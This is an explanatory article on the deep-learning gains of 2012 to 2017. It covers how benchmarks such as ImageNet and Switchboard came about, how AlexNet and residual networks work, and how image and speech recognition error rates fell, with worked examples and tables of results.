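# The rapid gains in AI performance of 2012 to 2017: their causes and why they made the field matter

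## What could AI do before 2012, and how was progress measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems to do tasks that people normally need intelligence for, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or playing chess. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s and have gone through long periods of disappointment. Between about 2012 and 2017, the best systems improved quickly on several tasks that researchers had studied for decades, and people outside computer science, including security specialists, began to take an interest.

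*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report by 26 people from universities, companies and policy groups, says that several years of rapid progress had given an old field "a greater and broader relevance". It lists five factors that help to explain these "sudden performance gains": the exponential growth of computing power; better learning algorithms, especially for deep neural networks; standard software frameworks, which let researchers repeat and vary experiments faster; larger and more widely available datasets; and more commercial investment. For the list it cites a 2015 review in the journal *Science*, whose abstract mentions only algorithms and theory, online data and cheap computation. The report does not rank the five factors or estimate how much each contributed.

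Their lead example is image recognition. They wrote that in about five years, the best systems went from sorting around 70% of images correctly to 98%, against a human benchmark of 95% (a figure that other researchers have questioned). But they warned against drawing broad conclusions from such cases. Much of robotics had changed far less over the decade, and researchers often crowd into a task because it is tractable, which partly explains the fast progress on popular tasks.

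### Learning from examples

Most of the systems behind these gains use machine learning. A programmer supplies examples and a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers fit the examples, instead of writing out rules. For a spam filter, these examples, called training data, can be thousands of emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. The researcher then runs the program on test data, which are examples not used in training, to find out whether it has learned a general pattern or only memorised the training data.

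The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised an early learning machine, the Perceptron, in 1957. Hardt and Recht explain in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021) that it read an image of 20 by 20 pixels through 400 photosensors, multiplied each reading by a number called a weight, and added up the results. It put the image in one class if the total was positive and in the other if not. After each mistake, the machine shifted its weights a little towards the right answer. Rosenblatt saw in experiments that if some set of weights could separate the images perfectly, the machine would make only a limited number of mistakes before it got them all right. This was soon proved as a theorem.

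A single layer of weights can recognise only a narrow range of patterns. A neural network overcomes this limit by arranging many simple units in layers, so that each layer works on the outputs of the one before. But a wrong answer at the final layer does not show which of the weights in the middle to change. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known with an article in *Nature* in 1986, solves this problem. It works back through the layers from the error at the output, calculating how much a small change in each weight would alter that error.

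Take a toy network with one input and two units in a row. The input is 2. The first unit multiplies it by a weight of 0.5, which gives 1, and the second multiplies that by a weight of 0.8, which gives a final output of 0.8. The correct answer is 1, so the output is 0.2 too low. Now consider the first weight. Raising it by 0.01 would raise the final output by 0.016, or 1.6 times as much, because the change passes through both the input (2) and the second weight (0.8). If the measure of error is the squared difference between output and answer, its slope with respect to the first weight is

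2 × (0.8 − 1) × 1.6 = −0.64.

The minus sign means that a larger weight would give a smaller error. The update rule is new weight = old weight − step size × slope. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.564. The same input then produces 0.9024, so the gap shrinks from 0.2 to just under 0.1.

A working network does this for all its weights, over many examples, often going through the whole training set many times. It also applies a non-linear function to each unit's output, because otherwise a stack of layers could do only what one layer can. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers. The arithmetic is simple, but there is a lot of it, which is one reason computing power and data are on the list of causes.

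### The field around 2010

By 2010 AI had been through two cycles of enthusiasm and retreat. In the 1960s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, gave AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions, and the laboratories promised far too much. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading researchers, gave a group of students one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system" (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*). Funding fell in the 1970s. A second boom in the 1980s centered on expert systems, programs that apply rules written from specialists' knowledge. It collapsed too. According to *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, was lowest around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

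Researchers still built useful systems during the lean years. At IBM, Fred Jelinek's group gave up on encoding the rules of language and instead trained statistical models on huge amounts of text, including 100 million words of legal documents from the company's own antitrust defence. By 1984 their system could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, though a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s a home computer could take usable dictation. In 2011 Apple built its Siri assistant into the iPhone, and IBM's Watson beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. By then search engines and spam filters relied on machine learning, and chess programs had been stronger than the best human players for years. Many of the people who built such systems avoided the term "artificial intelligence", which the slump had tainted, so some of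 the field's later prominence came from a change of label, in addition to any change in what the systems could do.

Recognising objects in photographs was much harder. The pixels in a picture of a dog change completely with the light, the angle and the breed. Researchers usually wrote a program that reduced each image to a list of measurements, called features, and then trained a fairly simple classifier on the list. In the 1960s a team at the Stanford Research Institute had already read handwritten characters this way, using 84 hand-made edge detectors and a classifier that learned by a version of Rosenblatt's rule. Around 2010 the features were more elaborate, but people still designed them. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) lists results for Pascal VOC 2007, a test of finding objects in photographs, scored out of 100. One result from 2011, which used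 the directions of edges and the texture of small patches, scored 34.3. The best listed score was 35.4 for 2010, 36.0 for 2011 and 43.7 for 2012, so computer vision was improving, though unevenly, before deep learning took it over.

Only a minority of researchers favoured neural networks, even though they worked. In 1996 the manufacturer NCR put a digit-reading network from Bell Labs into its commercial cheque readers. But other methods also scored well, which helps to explain why neural networks weren't more popular. Hardt and Recht reproduce a February 1999 ranking for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits usually split into 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

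| Method | Test error on MNIST, 1999 |
|---|---|
| Simple linear classifier | 12.0% |
| Nearest neighbours (copy the label of the most similar training images) | 5.0% |
| Best support vector machine | 0.8% |
| LeNet-5, a neural network | 0.8% |
| Several LeNet-4 networks combined | 0.7% |

A support vector machine sets the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The gap between the support vector machine and the winning neural networks was a tenth of a percentage point, or ten images out of 10,000, which is about what chance in the choice of test images would produce. Support vector methods took the lead for a while in the early 2000s. These results gave researchers little reason to prefer neural networks, which needed a lot of data and computing time. The standard AI textbook of 1995 gave neural networks one of its 27 chapters. Groups in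 Toronto, Montreal, New York and Lugano kept developing them, mostly outside the traditional centres of AI, and in 2012 a Toronto network called AlexNet won the leading image-recognition contest.

### Shared data and hidden answers

The MNIST ranking is meaningful only because every method was tested on the same images. Researchers had learned why this matters decades earlier. Around 1960 Woody Bledsoe and a colleague reported that their method read hand-printed characters with 78.4% accuracy. Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs tried the method on their own collection and got 19.6% (Orr and Kang, 2024, *AI as a Sport*). The Bell Labs collection held 1,800 characters, a set of 36 from each of 50 writers, and Highleyman mailed copies on punched cards to anyone who asked. Tests on it gave perhaps the first series of comparable scores with a human figure beside them. Bledsoe trained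 on 40 of the writers, tested on the other ten and had an error rate of about 60%. Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, reduced the error rate to 41.7% with the same split. The Stanford Research Institute team reached 31.7%, and found in an informal trial that people misread 15.7% of the characters.

Testing systems on shared data drew little notice at first, and became standard because money and trust were short. John Pierce, a senior figure at Bell Labs, had written in 1969 that speech-recognition researchers behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", and from 1975 to 1986 the US government paid for no research on speech recognition or machine translation. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, got the funding restarted in 1986 by making it possible to check the results. Each task had a precise definition, all teams worked from the same data, and a neutral body,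 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, did the scoring. In *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, Wayne wrote that the purpose was to secure technology the Defense Department needed, and stressed "objective performance evaluation".

An early product was TIMIT, a set of recordings of 630 speakers reading ten sentences each, divided into training and test portions. Its first version came out on CD-ROM in December 1988. Researchers complained at first that the regular tests were like being back in first grade. Then they began to score their own systems on data they had set aside, sometimes every hour, and kept the changes that helped. Some laboratories took part without DARPA money.

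This way of working is called the common task framework, and a task organised this way is a benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka break a benchmark into four parts: a problem that specifies what to predict, a standard dataset split into training and test sets, a scoring rule, and a public leaderboard. The split is the most important part. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states the rule for training as "anything goes on the training set", while the test set decides the ranking. Contest organisers often keep the test answers secret. Netflix did so in 2006, when it published 100 million film ratings and offered $1 million for a 10% improvement on its own recommendations. About 40,000 teams formed. The winners reached the target in 2009 with a blend of 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used it because the extra accuracy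 did not justify the engineering work.

The basic measure is the error rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of test examples. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, it is a fair estimate of how a system would do on new cases if the test data had no influence on the system, the examples are independent draws from the same source as the new cases, and there are plenty of them. (The first condition is now hard to check, because current models train on vast crawls of the web and nobody can be sure what the training data included.) An accuracy of 98% therefore applies only to more pictures of the same sort, with labels chosen in the same way, and any claim about vision in general needs further argument.

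Most of the scores cited for early deep learning come from the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest that ran from 2010 to 2017. Entrants trained their systems on roughly a million photographs in 1,000 categories, then had them label new ones. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which the correct label was not among the system's five best guesses. A system that includes the right label for 920 photographs out of 1,000 has a top-5 error of 8%. Random guessing would give 99.5%. Systems were allowed five guesses because a photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mug and a lamp, but the dataset records only one label for it. The percentages that Brundage and colleagues quote for image recognition are also top-5 figures, and a system allowed only one guess would do worse.

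### Putting the scores in one place

By 2017 there were benchmarks for dozens of tasks, with results scattered across thousands of papers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that campaigns for civil liberties in technology, could not find a good single place to look up the best results, so that year it launched the AI Progress Measurement project to provide one. Its interest was mainly in policy. It wanted to know which kinds of AI would soon need legal, political or technical attention, and how much of the excitement reflected real progress.

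Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser ran the project as a public online notebook that anyone could contribute to. They took scores from blog posts, specialist websites and review articles, and turned to research papers when those sources didn't have the scores they needed. The notebook sorts its entries into problems, metrics and measurements. For example, image classification is a problem, error on ImageNet is a metric for it, and one system's result on a given date is a measurement.

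The results were uneven across tasks. Eckersley and Nasser judged that board games such as chess were largely solved, with programs playing better than the best humans, and that learning systems now played most Atari video games better than people. Writing a program from a description in ordinary language remained "a very unsolved problem". On multiple-choice elementary school science questions, the Allen Institute's Aristo system got 61.3% right in the test set, but only 36.3% when the questions included diagrams.

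The image recognition graph in the 2018 misuse report was copied from this notebook on 25 August 2017. Eckersley also co-wrote the report, and the notebook includes scores collected by two of his co-authors, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage. This overlap hardly affects the accuracy of the numbers, which came from published research. The larger worry is selection, because a task can have a rising line on a graph only after somebody has built a dataset and a scoring rule for it. EFF acknowledged at the launch that many AI problems were still too hard to have either.

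## Why did image recognition improve so sharply in 2012?

The best-known record of this progress comes from the ImageNet challenge. The winning systems in 2010 and 2011 had top-5 error rates above 25%. AlexNet, a deep network, cut the error to 16.4% in 2012, and every later winner was also a deep network. In the last contest, in 2017, the winning error was about 2.3%, roughly the 98% accuracy that Brundage and colleagues quoted.

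| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Share of the previous error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two US universities | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.57% | 47% |

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by the contest's organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, reports the results up to 2014. The organisers calculated that chance in the choice of test images could move AlexNet's score by only about 0.4 points either way. The runner-up in 2012, a team from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%, and the other four teams did worse, so no other team improved on the 2011 winner. The Toronto team also entered a version trained on extra photographs from outside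 the contest's training set, which had an error of 15.3%.

Comparisons between years are slightly unreliable, because the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012. But the Toronto team also tested AlexNet on the 2010 photographs. Its error rate was 17.0%, against 28.2% for the 2010 winner and 25.7% for the best method published since. The gap is nearly as large on identical pictures, so easier categories can't explain the improvement.

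### The method that won in 2011

The Xerox system was a very refined example of the older approach, which used hand-designed features and a simple classifier. Sánchez and Perronnin described the method in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification* and tested it on the 2010 photographs.

The program took about 10,000 small patches from each photograph, at several sizes. It computed a SIFT descriptor for each patch, a list of numbers giving the strength of the edges in each direction, and shortened the list to 64 numbers. A second type of descriptor did the same for colour.

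The next step was to turn thousands of patches into one description of the whole picture, called a Fisher vector. The researchers fitted a statistical model to a large collection of patches, which gave them 1,024 typical kinds of patch. Each kind had an average and a spread for each of the 64 numbers. For a new photograph, the program recorded how its patches differed from these averages and spreads. Suppose that one kind of patch has an average of 0.5 on some measurement and a standard deviation of 0.1. A patch of that kind with a value of 0.7 then scores (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.1 = 2, and the program combined such scores over all the patches. It did this for the full picture and again for its top, middle and bottom. Each photograph therefore became a list of

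2 × 64 × 1,024 × 4 = 524,288

numbers for each type of descriptor, where the 2 stands for the average and the spread. The uncompressed lists for the 2010 dataset would have filled about 2.8 terabytes, and much of the paper is about compressing them.

Finally, 1,000 linear classifiers, one per category, each computed a weighted sum of the numbers, and the categories with the five highest sums became the five guesses. Training took about three and a half days for each type of descriptor on a machine with 16 processors.

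Only this last step learned from the labels. If the edge measurements left out a detail that distinguishes a leopard from a jaguar, training couldn't change the measurements to include it.

### How AlexNet works

AlexNet, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), starts from the pixels and learns the weights in all eight of its layers. It has 650,000 units and 60 million weights. The only preparation of the images was to scale each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and subtract each pixel's average value over the training set.

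The first five layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 might slide across a row of pixels with the brightness values 10, 10, 10, 80, 80, 80. The first sum is −10 + 0 + 10 = 0, and the second is −10 + 0 + 80 = 70. The four sums are 0, 70, 70 and 0, so the filter responds only at the edge between dark and light.

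In AlexNet's first layer, each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which makes 363 weights. The layer has 96 filters, and each is applied at 55 × 55 positions, so 34,848 weights produce 290,400 outputs. A layer that connected every pixel value to every output would need about 44 billion weights. The saving depends on the assumption that a pattern useful in one part of a picture is useful in the others. No one specified the patterns in advance. After training, many of the first-layer filters responded to edges at particular angles, much like the measurements people had designed by hand, and others responded to blobs of colour.

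Each unit then applies the function

f(x) = max(0, x),

which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. Units of this type are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Earlier networks mostly used S-shaped functions such as tanh, which flatten out when the sum is large. At a sum of 3, the slope of tanh is only about 0.01. Backpropagation multiplies by this slope on its way back through the layers, so the corrections to earlier weights become tiny and learning slows down. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for any positive sum. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the same network with tanh.

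Pooling layers follow three of the convolutional layers. They keep only the largest output in each 3-by-3 square of neighbouring positions, which shrinks the data and makes the result less sensitive to small shifts of an object. Each unit in the last three layers connects to every unit in the layer before, and the final layer produces a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

A network with 60 million weights can easily memorise 1.2 million photographs, and the team used two main methods to prevent this. The first was to alter the training images by cutting random squares of 224 by 224 pixels out of each photograph, mirroring some of them, and varying the colour and brightness. Cropping and mirroring alone gave 2,048 variants of each picture, though these closely resembled one another. The second method, dropout, switches off each unit in two of the last layers with a probability of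 one half for each training image. A unit then can't depend on particular other units, so it has to learn something that is useful in many combinations. After training, all units are on, and their outputs are halved to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted badly.

### Why graphics processors suit the work

GPUs were originally built to draw computer graphics, which requires doing the same short calculation for millions of pixels. A GPU has hundreds of simple cores, while an ordinary processor has a few powerful ones that are better at long chains of varied instructions. Neural networks, like graphics, repeat short calculations many times. AlexNet's first layer needs 290,400 sums of 363 products, or about 105 million multiplications per picture, and none of these sums depends on another. A filter also uses the same weights at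 every position, so the chip can fetch them from memory once and use them many times. The program processed 128 photographs at a time, which gave the chip more calculations to do at once.

Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Lugano found in 2011 that their convolutional network ran about 60 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. AlexNet trained for five to six days, going through the 1.2 million photographs about 90 times at more than 200 a second. If the same ratio held, the training would have taken most of a year without GPUs. The older method was also slow, since the two types of descriptor in the Xerox system needed about seven days between them.

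Memory was the tighter limit. The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes on one Nvidia GTX 580, a card that sold for $500 at launch, so the team used two. They put half of the filters on each card and transferred results between them only at certain layers. Krizhevsky ran the cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. The team expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

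### What each part added

Krizhevsky and colleagues compared versions of the network with and without certain parts. The first five rows below are for single networks. The last two are from the 2012 contest, where the team averaged the predictions of several networks.

| Change | Fall in top-1 error (points) | Fall in top-5 error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs, with twice as many filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
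| Damping a unit when units from other filters respond strongly at the same spot | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Pooling squares that overlap | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Averaging the answers for ten crops of each test photograph | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Varying colour and brightness in training | more than 1 | not given |
| Averaging five networks instead of using one | not given | 1.8 |
| Adding two networks trained on extra photographs | not given | 1.1 |

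Top-1 error counts only a system's single best guess. The first four changes reduced top-5 error by 4.0 points in total, if their effects add up. But a single AlexNet beat the Xerox method by 8.7 points on the 2010 photographs. More than half of that lead must therefore have come from the basic design and the parts that were not scored separately, including ReLUs, dropout and random cropping. These three helped mainly by making it possible to train such a large network. The team wrote that they could not have experimented with networks of this size using the older type of unit.

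Depth also mattered. Removing any one of the middle convolutional layers raised top-1 error by about 2 points, although each held no more than 1% of the weights. The comparison between the one-GPU and two-GPU networks probably understates the value of size, because the one-GPU network's last layers, which hold most of the weights, were nearly as large as those of the two-GPU network.

Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, who developed the rival method, accepted the result in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector* (2013), but pointed out that AlexNet had learned from cropped and recoloured copies of the photographs, which their own system had not used. The comparison was therefore not quite even, and none of these papers measured how much the copies would have helped Fisher vectors.

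On a harder task, with about 10,000 categories and one guess per picture, Fisher vectors got 21.9% right and an enlarged AlexNet got 32.6%, but a nine-layer network by Quoc Le and colleagues got only 19.2%. (The two networks' scores are on a slightly more generous scale, which gives more weight to categories with many pictures.) Le's network had learned its features by compressing and reconstructing images, without using the labels, and a linear classifier then sorted the images into categories. Having many layers was evidently not enough, and although the two networks differed in other ways too, the result fits the view that AlexNet gained a lot from training all its layers on the labels.

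### Why these parts had not won earlier

Most of AlexNet's parts were old. Kunihiko Fukushima proposed an early convolutional network in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. AlexNet is essentially the same design on a much larger scale. Researchers had run convolutional networks on GPUs since 2006, and the Lugano group's network won four image contests on narrower subjects, such as traffic signs, between May 2011 and September 2012. Krizhevsky and colleagues described their two-GPU arrangement as somewhat similar to the Lugano design.

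Above all, the earlier networks lacked labelled photographs. Digits are simple enough to learn from 60,000 examples, but photographs of objects vary far more, and most labelled collections had only tens of thousands of them. Caltech 101, a standard test, usually provided 15 to 30 training images per category, so few that a large network would have memorised them.

Sánchez and Perronnin, who had no stake in neural networks, found the same relationship between model size and data in their own method. They trained classifiers on photographs from Flickr and scored them out of 100. When they increased the training set from 45,000 images to 926,000, the score rose by 0.6 points for a system with 16 kinds of patch and by 5.3 points for one with 256. A big model is worth having only if there is enough data to train it, and for photographs there wasn't enough until Fei-Fei Li and colleagues built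 ImageNet with the help of paid online workers.

But the contest had offered its million training images since 2010, so data alone doesn't explain why the change came in 2012. Some of the methods were recent. Vinod Nair and Hinton had published their work on ReLUs in 2010, and the first paper on dropout appeared only in 2012. Krizhevsky also had to write his own software for training such networks on GPUs, because there was none ready-made.

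There was also little interest in the experiment. In a prologue for a 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recalled that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun's group because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This is the winners' account, but the entry lists support it, since the leading teams of 2010 and 2011 all relied on hand-designed features. In 2011 Hinton asked Jitendra Malik, a prominent sceptic, what it would take to convince him. Malik suggested the Pascal contest, Hinton replied that its dataset was too small, and Malik then suggested ImageNet. Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky to try it.

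### Making networks much deeper

The rest of the field switched to deep convolutional networks within a year or two. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used these networks. The training photographs for the main task stayed the same after 2012, so the fall in the error rate from 16.4% to 6.7% by 2014 can't have come from more data.

A separate contest, which required systems to find every object in a picture, allows a rough comparison of the effects of data and methods because its organisers did enlarge the training set. The winning score rose from 22.6 out of 100 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014. Russakovsky and colleagues reported that the 2013 winning team's system gained 3.7 points when trained on the larger set. That team's improved method then gained almost 6 more points on the same data.

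The most obvious change in the networks was the number of layers. AlexNet had eight, while the two best entries of 2014 had 19 and 22. The 19-layer network, VGG from the University of Oxford, used filters of only 3 by 3 positions. Two such layers in a row cover a 5 by 5 area with 18 weights instead of 25, and they apply the ReLU function twice. Adding layers beyond this point slowed training and reduced accuracy.

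Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google addressed the first in *Batch Normalization* (2015). They argued that a change in the early weights alters the numbers that reach the later layers, which then have to keep readjusting. To put these numbers on a standard scale, their method takes each unit's outputs for the current batch of training images, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. Outputs of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do outputs of 20, 40, 60 and 80. The network also learns two numbers per unit that can stretch and shift the result where that helps. With this method, the best ImageNet network of the time reached its previous accuracy in 7% of the training steps, and then went well beyond it. Other researchers have since disputed the explanation, but Ioffe and Szegedy measured the reduction in steps directly.

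In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft found that adding layers to a plain network could make it less accurate even on the images it had trained on. Overfitting can't explain this, because it lowers the error on training images and raises it on new ones. In principle a deeper network can always do at least as well as a shallower one, since the additional layers could pass on their input unchanged, but the training procedure failed to find that solution.

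Their remedy was to build the unchanged input into the design. A shortcut carries the input around a pair of layers and adds it to what those layers produce. If the input is x and the layers compute F(x), the output is

x + F(x).

With a shortcut, the layers have to learn only the difference, or residual, between the input and the desired output, so these shortcuts are called residual connections. Suppose a unit receives 5 and should pass on 5.2. The layers in a plain network must produce the whole 5.2, while layers with a shortcut need to produce only 0.2. If the output should equal the input, the weights can go to zero, which is much easier to learn than an exact copy.

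The team tested the idea by training networks of 18 and 34 layers, with and without shortcuts. According to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), a review of the main designs, the plain 34-layer network had a higher training error and lower accuracy than the plain 18-layer one. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network was clearly better on both measures. Since the increase in depth was the same in both cases, this is good evidence that the shortcuts caused the reversal.

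The researchers then built a network with 152 layers. *Fathom* (2016), a study of computing workloads, noted that this was almost seven times as many as in the deepest leading network before it. A single network of this depth had a top-5 error of 4.49% on the validation images, which teams use to check their systems before the final test, compared with 7.89% for GoogLeNet. With only one guess per image, the 152-layer network was still wrong on 19.38% of them. A combination of several residual networks won the 2015 competition with a top-5 error of 3.57%.

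### How sudden was the change?

The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. At the earlier pace, the second fall would have taken 3.9 years (9.4 / 2.4). If we compare only results on the 2010 photographs, which avoids the changes in categories, the figure is 3.5 years (8.7 / 2.5).

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, examined the question more formally as part of a search for technologies that had jumped far ahead of their earlier trend. For AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, published in February 2020, the researchers drew a straight line through the earlier results and asked how many years ahead of it AlexNet was. They did this on three scales, because going from 50% to 49% is presumably easier than going from 2% to 1%. The logarithm and the reciprocal of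 the error both give more credit for improvements when the error is already low. The calculation is easy to repeat from the winning scores:

| Scale | Change 2010–2011 | Change 2011–2012 | Years at the earlier pace | Minus the year that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 1 / error | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

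The figures in the last column round to the 3, 4 and 6 years that AI Impacts reported. The group counts a jump as large only if it exceeds ten years of earlier progress, so it did not count AlexNet as one.

That verdict rests on very little data. The two earlier contests give only one interval from which to measure the trend, and the researchers called the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". On the simplest scale, the jump was 3.9 years before subtracting the year that passed, but it would have been 7.4 if the 2011 winner had scored one percentage point worse and 2.5 if it had scored one point better. The threshold is also strict for a contest only two years old.

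AlexNet began a much faster trend. If it had been a one-time improvement, progress should have gone back to something like its old pace, when the winner removed 9% of the previous year's error. Instead, the next three winners removed 29%, 43% and 47%. On this measure, 2014 and 2015 both brought bigger improvements than 2012.

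## How did the gains reach speech, translation and reading?

Speech recognition moved to deep networks before image recognition did. In 2011, a year before AlexNet, researchers at Microsoft used a deep network to remove about a third of the errors in transcripts of telephone calls. Deep networks spread to translation from 2014 and to tests of reading from 2016. These tasks raised a difficulty that ImageNet did not, because a sentence can have any length and its translation usually has a different length. Photographs can all be scaled to give a network the same number of inputs, and the answer in ImageNet is a single label.

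### Scoring a transcript

The standard measure for speech is the word error rate. A scoring program lines up the system's transcript with a correct one and finds the smallest number of changes that separate them. These are wrong words (substitutions, S), missing words (deletions, D) and added words (insertions, I). If the correct transcript has N words,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose someone says "I think it was a good movie but too long" and the system writes "think it is a good movie but is too long". It has dropped "I", written "is" for "was" and added a second "is". That makes three errors in ten spoken words, so the error rate is 30%. Writing "can" for "can't" would also count as one error, although it reverses the meaning. For this reason, Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016), a linguistics blog post, suggested that it might be time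 to look beyond the overall rate.

### Deep networks replace Gaussian mixtures

A speech recogniser of about 2010 cut the recording into frames of 25 milliseconds, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and reduced each frame to a few dozen numbers. An acoustic model then estimated how well each frame fitted each of several thousand short sounds, such as the beginning of an "e" between an "s" and a "t". A hidden Markov model linked these sounds into words and allowed for faster and slower speakers. A separate language model gave the probability of each sequence of words. For a recording a, the program looked for the words w with the highest value of

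P(a | w) × P(w),

where P(a | w) is the probability of the recording given the words. "Too long" and "two long" sound the same, so the first factor is about equal for both, and the language model decides in favour of "too long".

The acoustic model described each sound with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped curves showing the values that the numbers in a frame usually take. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, a joint review by four research groups, explained that the usual type of mixture works well only if these numbers are nearly independent of one another. Neighbouring frames are very similar, so giving a mixture several at once helps little, even though a sound is much easier to identify with the sounds around it.

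A neural network does not have this restriction. It typically took 11 frames at a time and produced a probability for every sound. The rest of the recogniser needed the reverse, the probability of the audio given the sound, so the researchers divided each output by how common the sound was. For example, if the network gives 0.5 to a sound that fills 10% of frames and 0.3 to one that fills 2%, the results are 5 and 15, so the rarer sound fits the audio better.

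Researchers had tried this with small networks in the early 1990s, but the gains were too small to displace Gaussian mixtures. From 2009 deep networks did well on TIMIT, the collection of read sentences from the 1980s. Next came voice searches on mobile phones, where the share of sentences with a mistake fell from 36.2% to 30.4%. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, then took on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers on a set topic. On one set of test calls, the word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. Hinton and colleagues list the steps for another set, the one that later records refer to:

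| Acoustic model | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 23.6% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame at a time | 26.0% |
| The same, with five more frames on each side | 22.4% |
| Seven hidden layers | 17.1% |
| The same, after improving the training labels | 16.4% |
| The same, with about two-thirds of the weights set to zero | 16.1% |

A hidden layer is one between the input and the output. The shallow network with neighbouring frames and the first seven-layer network both had 45 million weights, so the 5.3-point fall between them came from depth, not size. A special method of setting the initial weights, which had revived interest in deep networks, produced a further fall of less than one point.

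The comparison slightly overstates the deep network's advantage, because the Gaussian system at the top of the table was fairly simple. Yu, Seide and Li (2012) also reported an error rate of 17.1% for their group's best Gaussian system, which adapted to each speaker, processed the recording several times and was trained on 2,000 hours of speech. The deep network had an error rate only one percentage point lower, but it was trained on 309 hours of speech and processed the recording once.

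Switchboard also showed the largest improvement of the tasks in the 2012 review. Deep networks removed 23% of the errors in Google's voice input, 9% on YouTube videos and 7% on broadcast news. Errors fell on every task, though, and three separate companies had found this. *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Seide, 2013) dated the advance to 2010 and called it arguably the largest gain from any single technique in speech recognition. Hinton and colleagues instead credited the largest gain to the method for training hidden Markov models, from about forty years earlier. The move to deep learning therefore began before AlexNet, which made it much more visible.

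### Switchboard from 2011 to 2017

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) lists earlier Switchboard error rates of 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000 and 15.2% in 2004. The test calls differed, so the trend is only approximate. Progress then stalled at around 15% until deep networks arrived. IBM's system had reached 8.0%, and its developers expected machines to match people within a decade.

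Seventeen months later, Microsoft announced that it had done so. *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported 6.2% in September, and the same team reported 5.9% in October, which it later revised to 5.8%. The next records came from *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) and *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017). The last column below is for CallHome, a set of less formal calls between friends and relatives.

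| Date | System or people | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Microsoft, first deep network | 16.1% | – |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 14.1% |
| 2016 | IBM | 6.6% | 12.2% |
| October 2016 | Microsoft (revised figures) | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | – |
| 2016 | Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| 2017 | IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |

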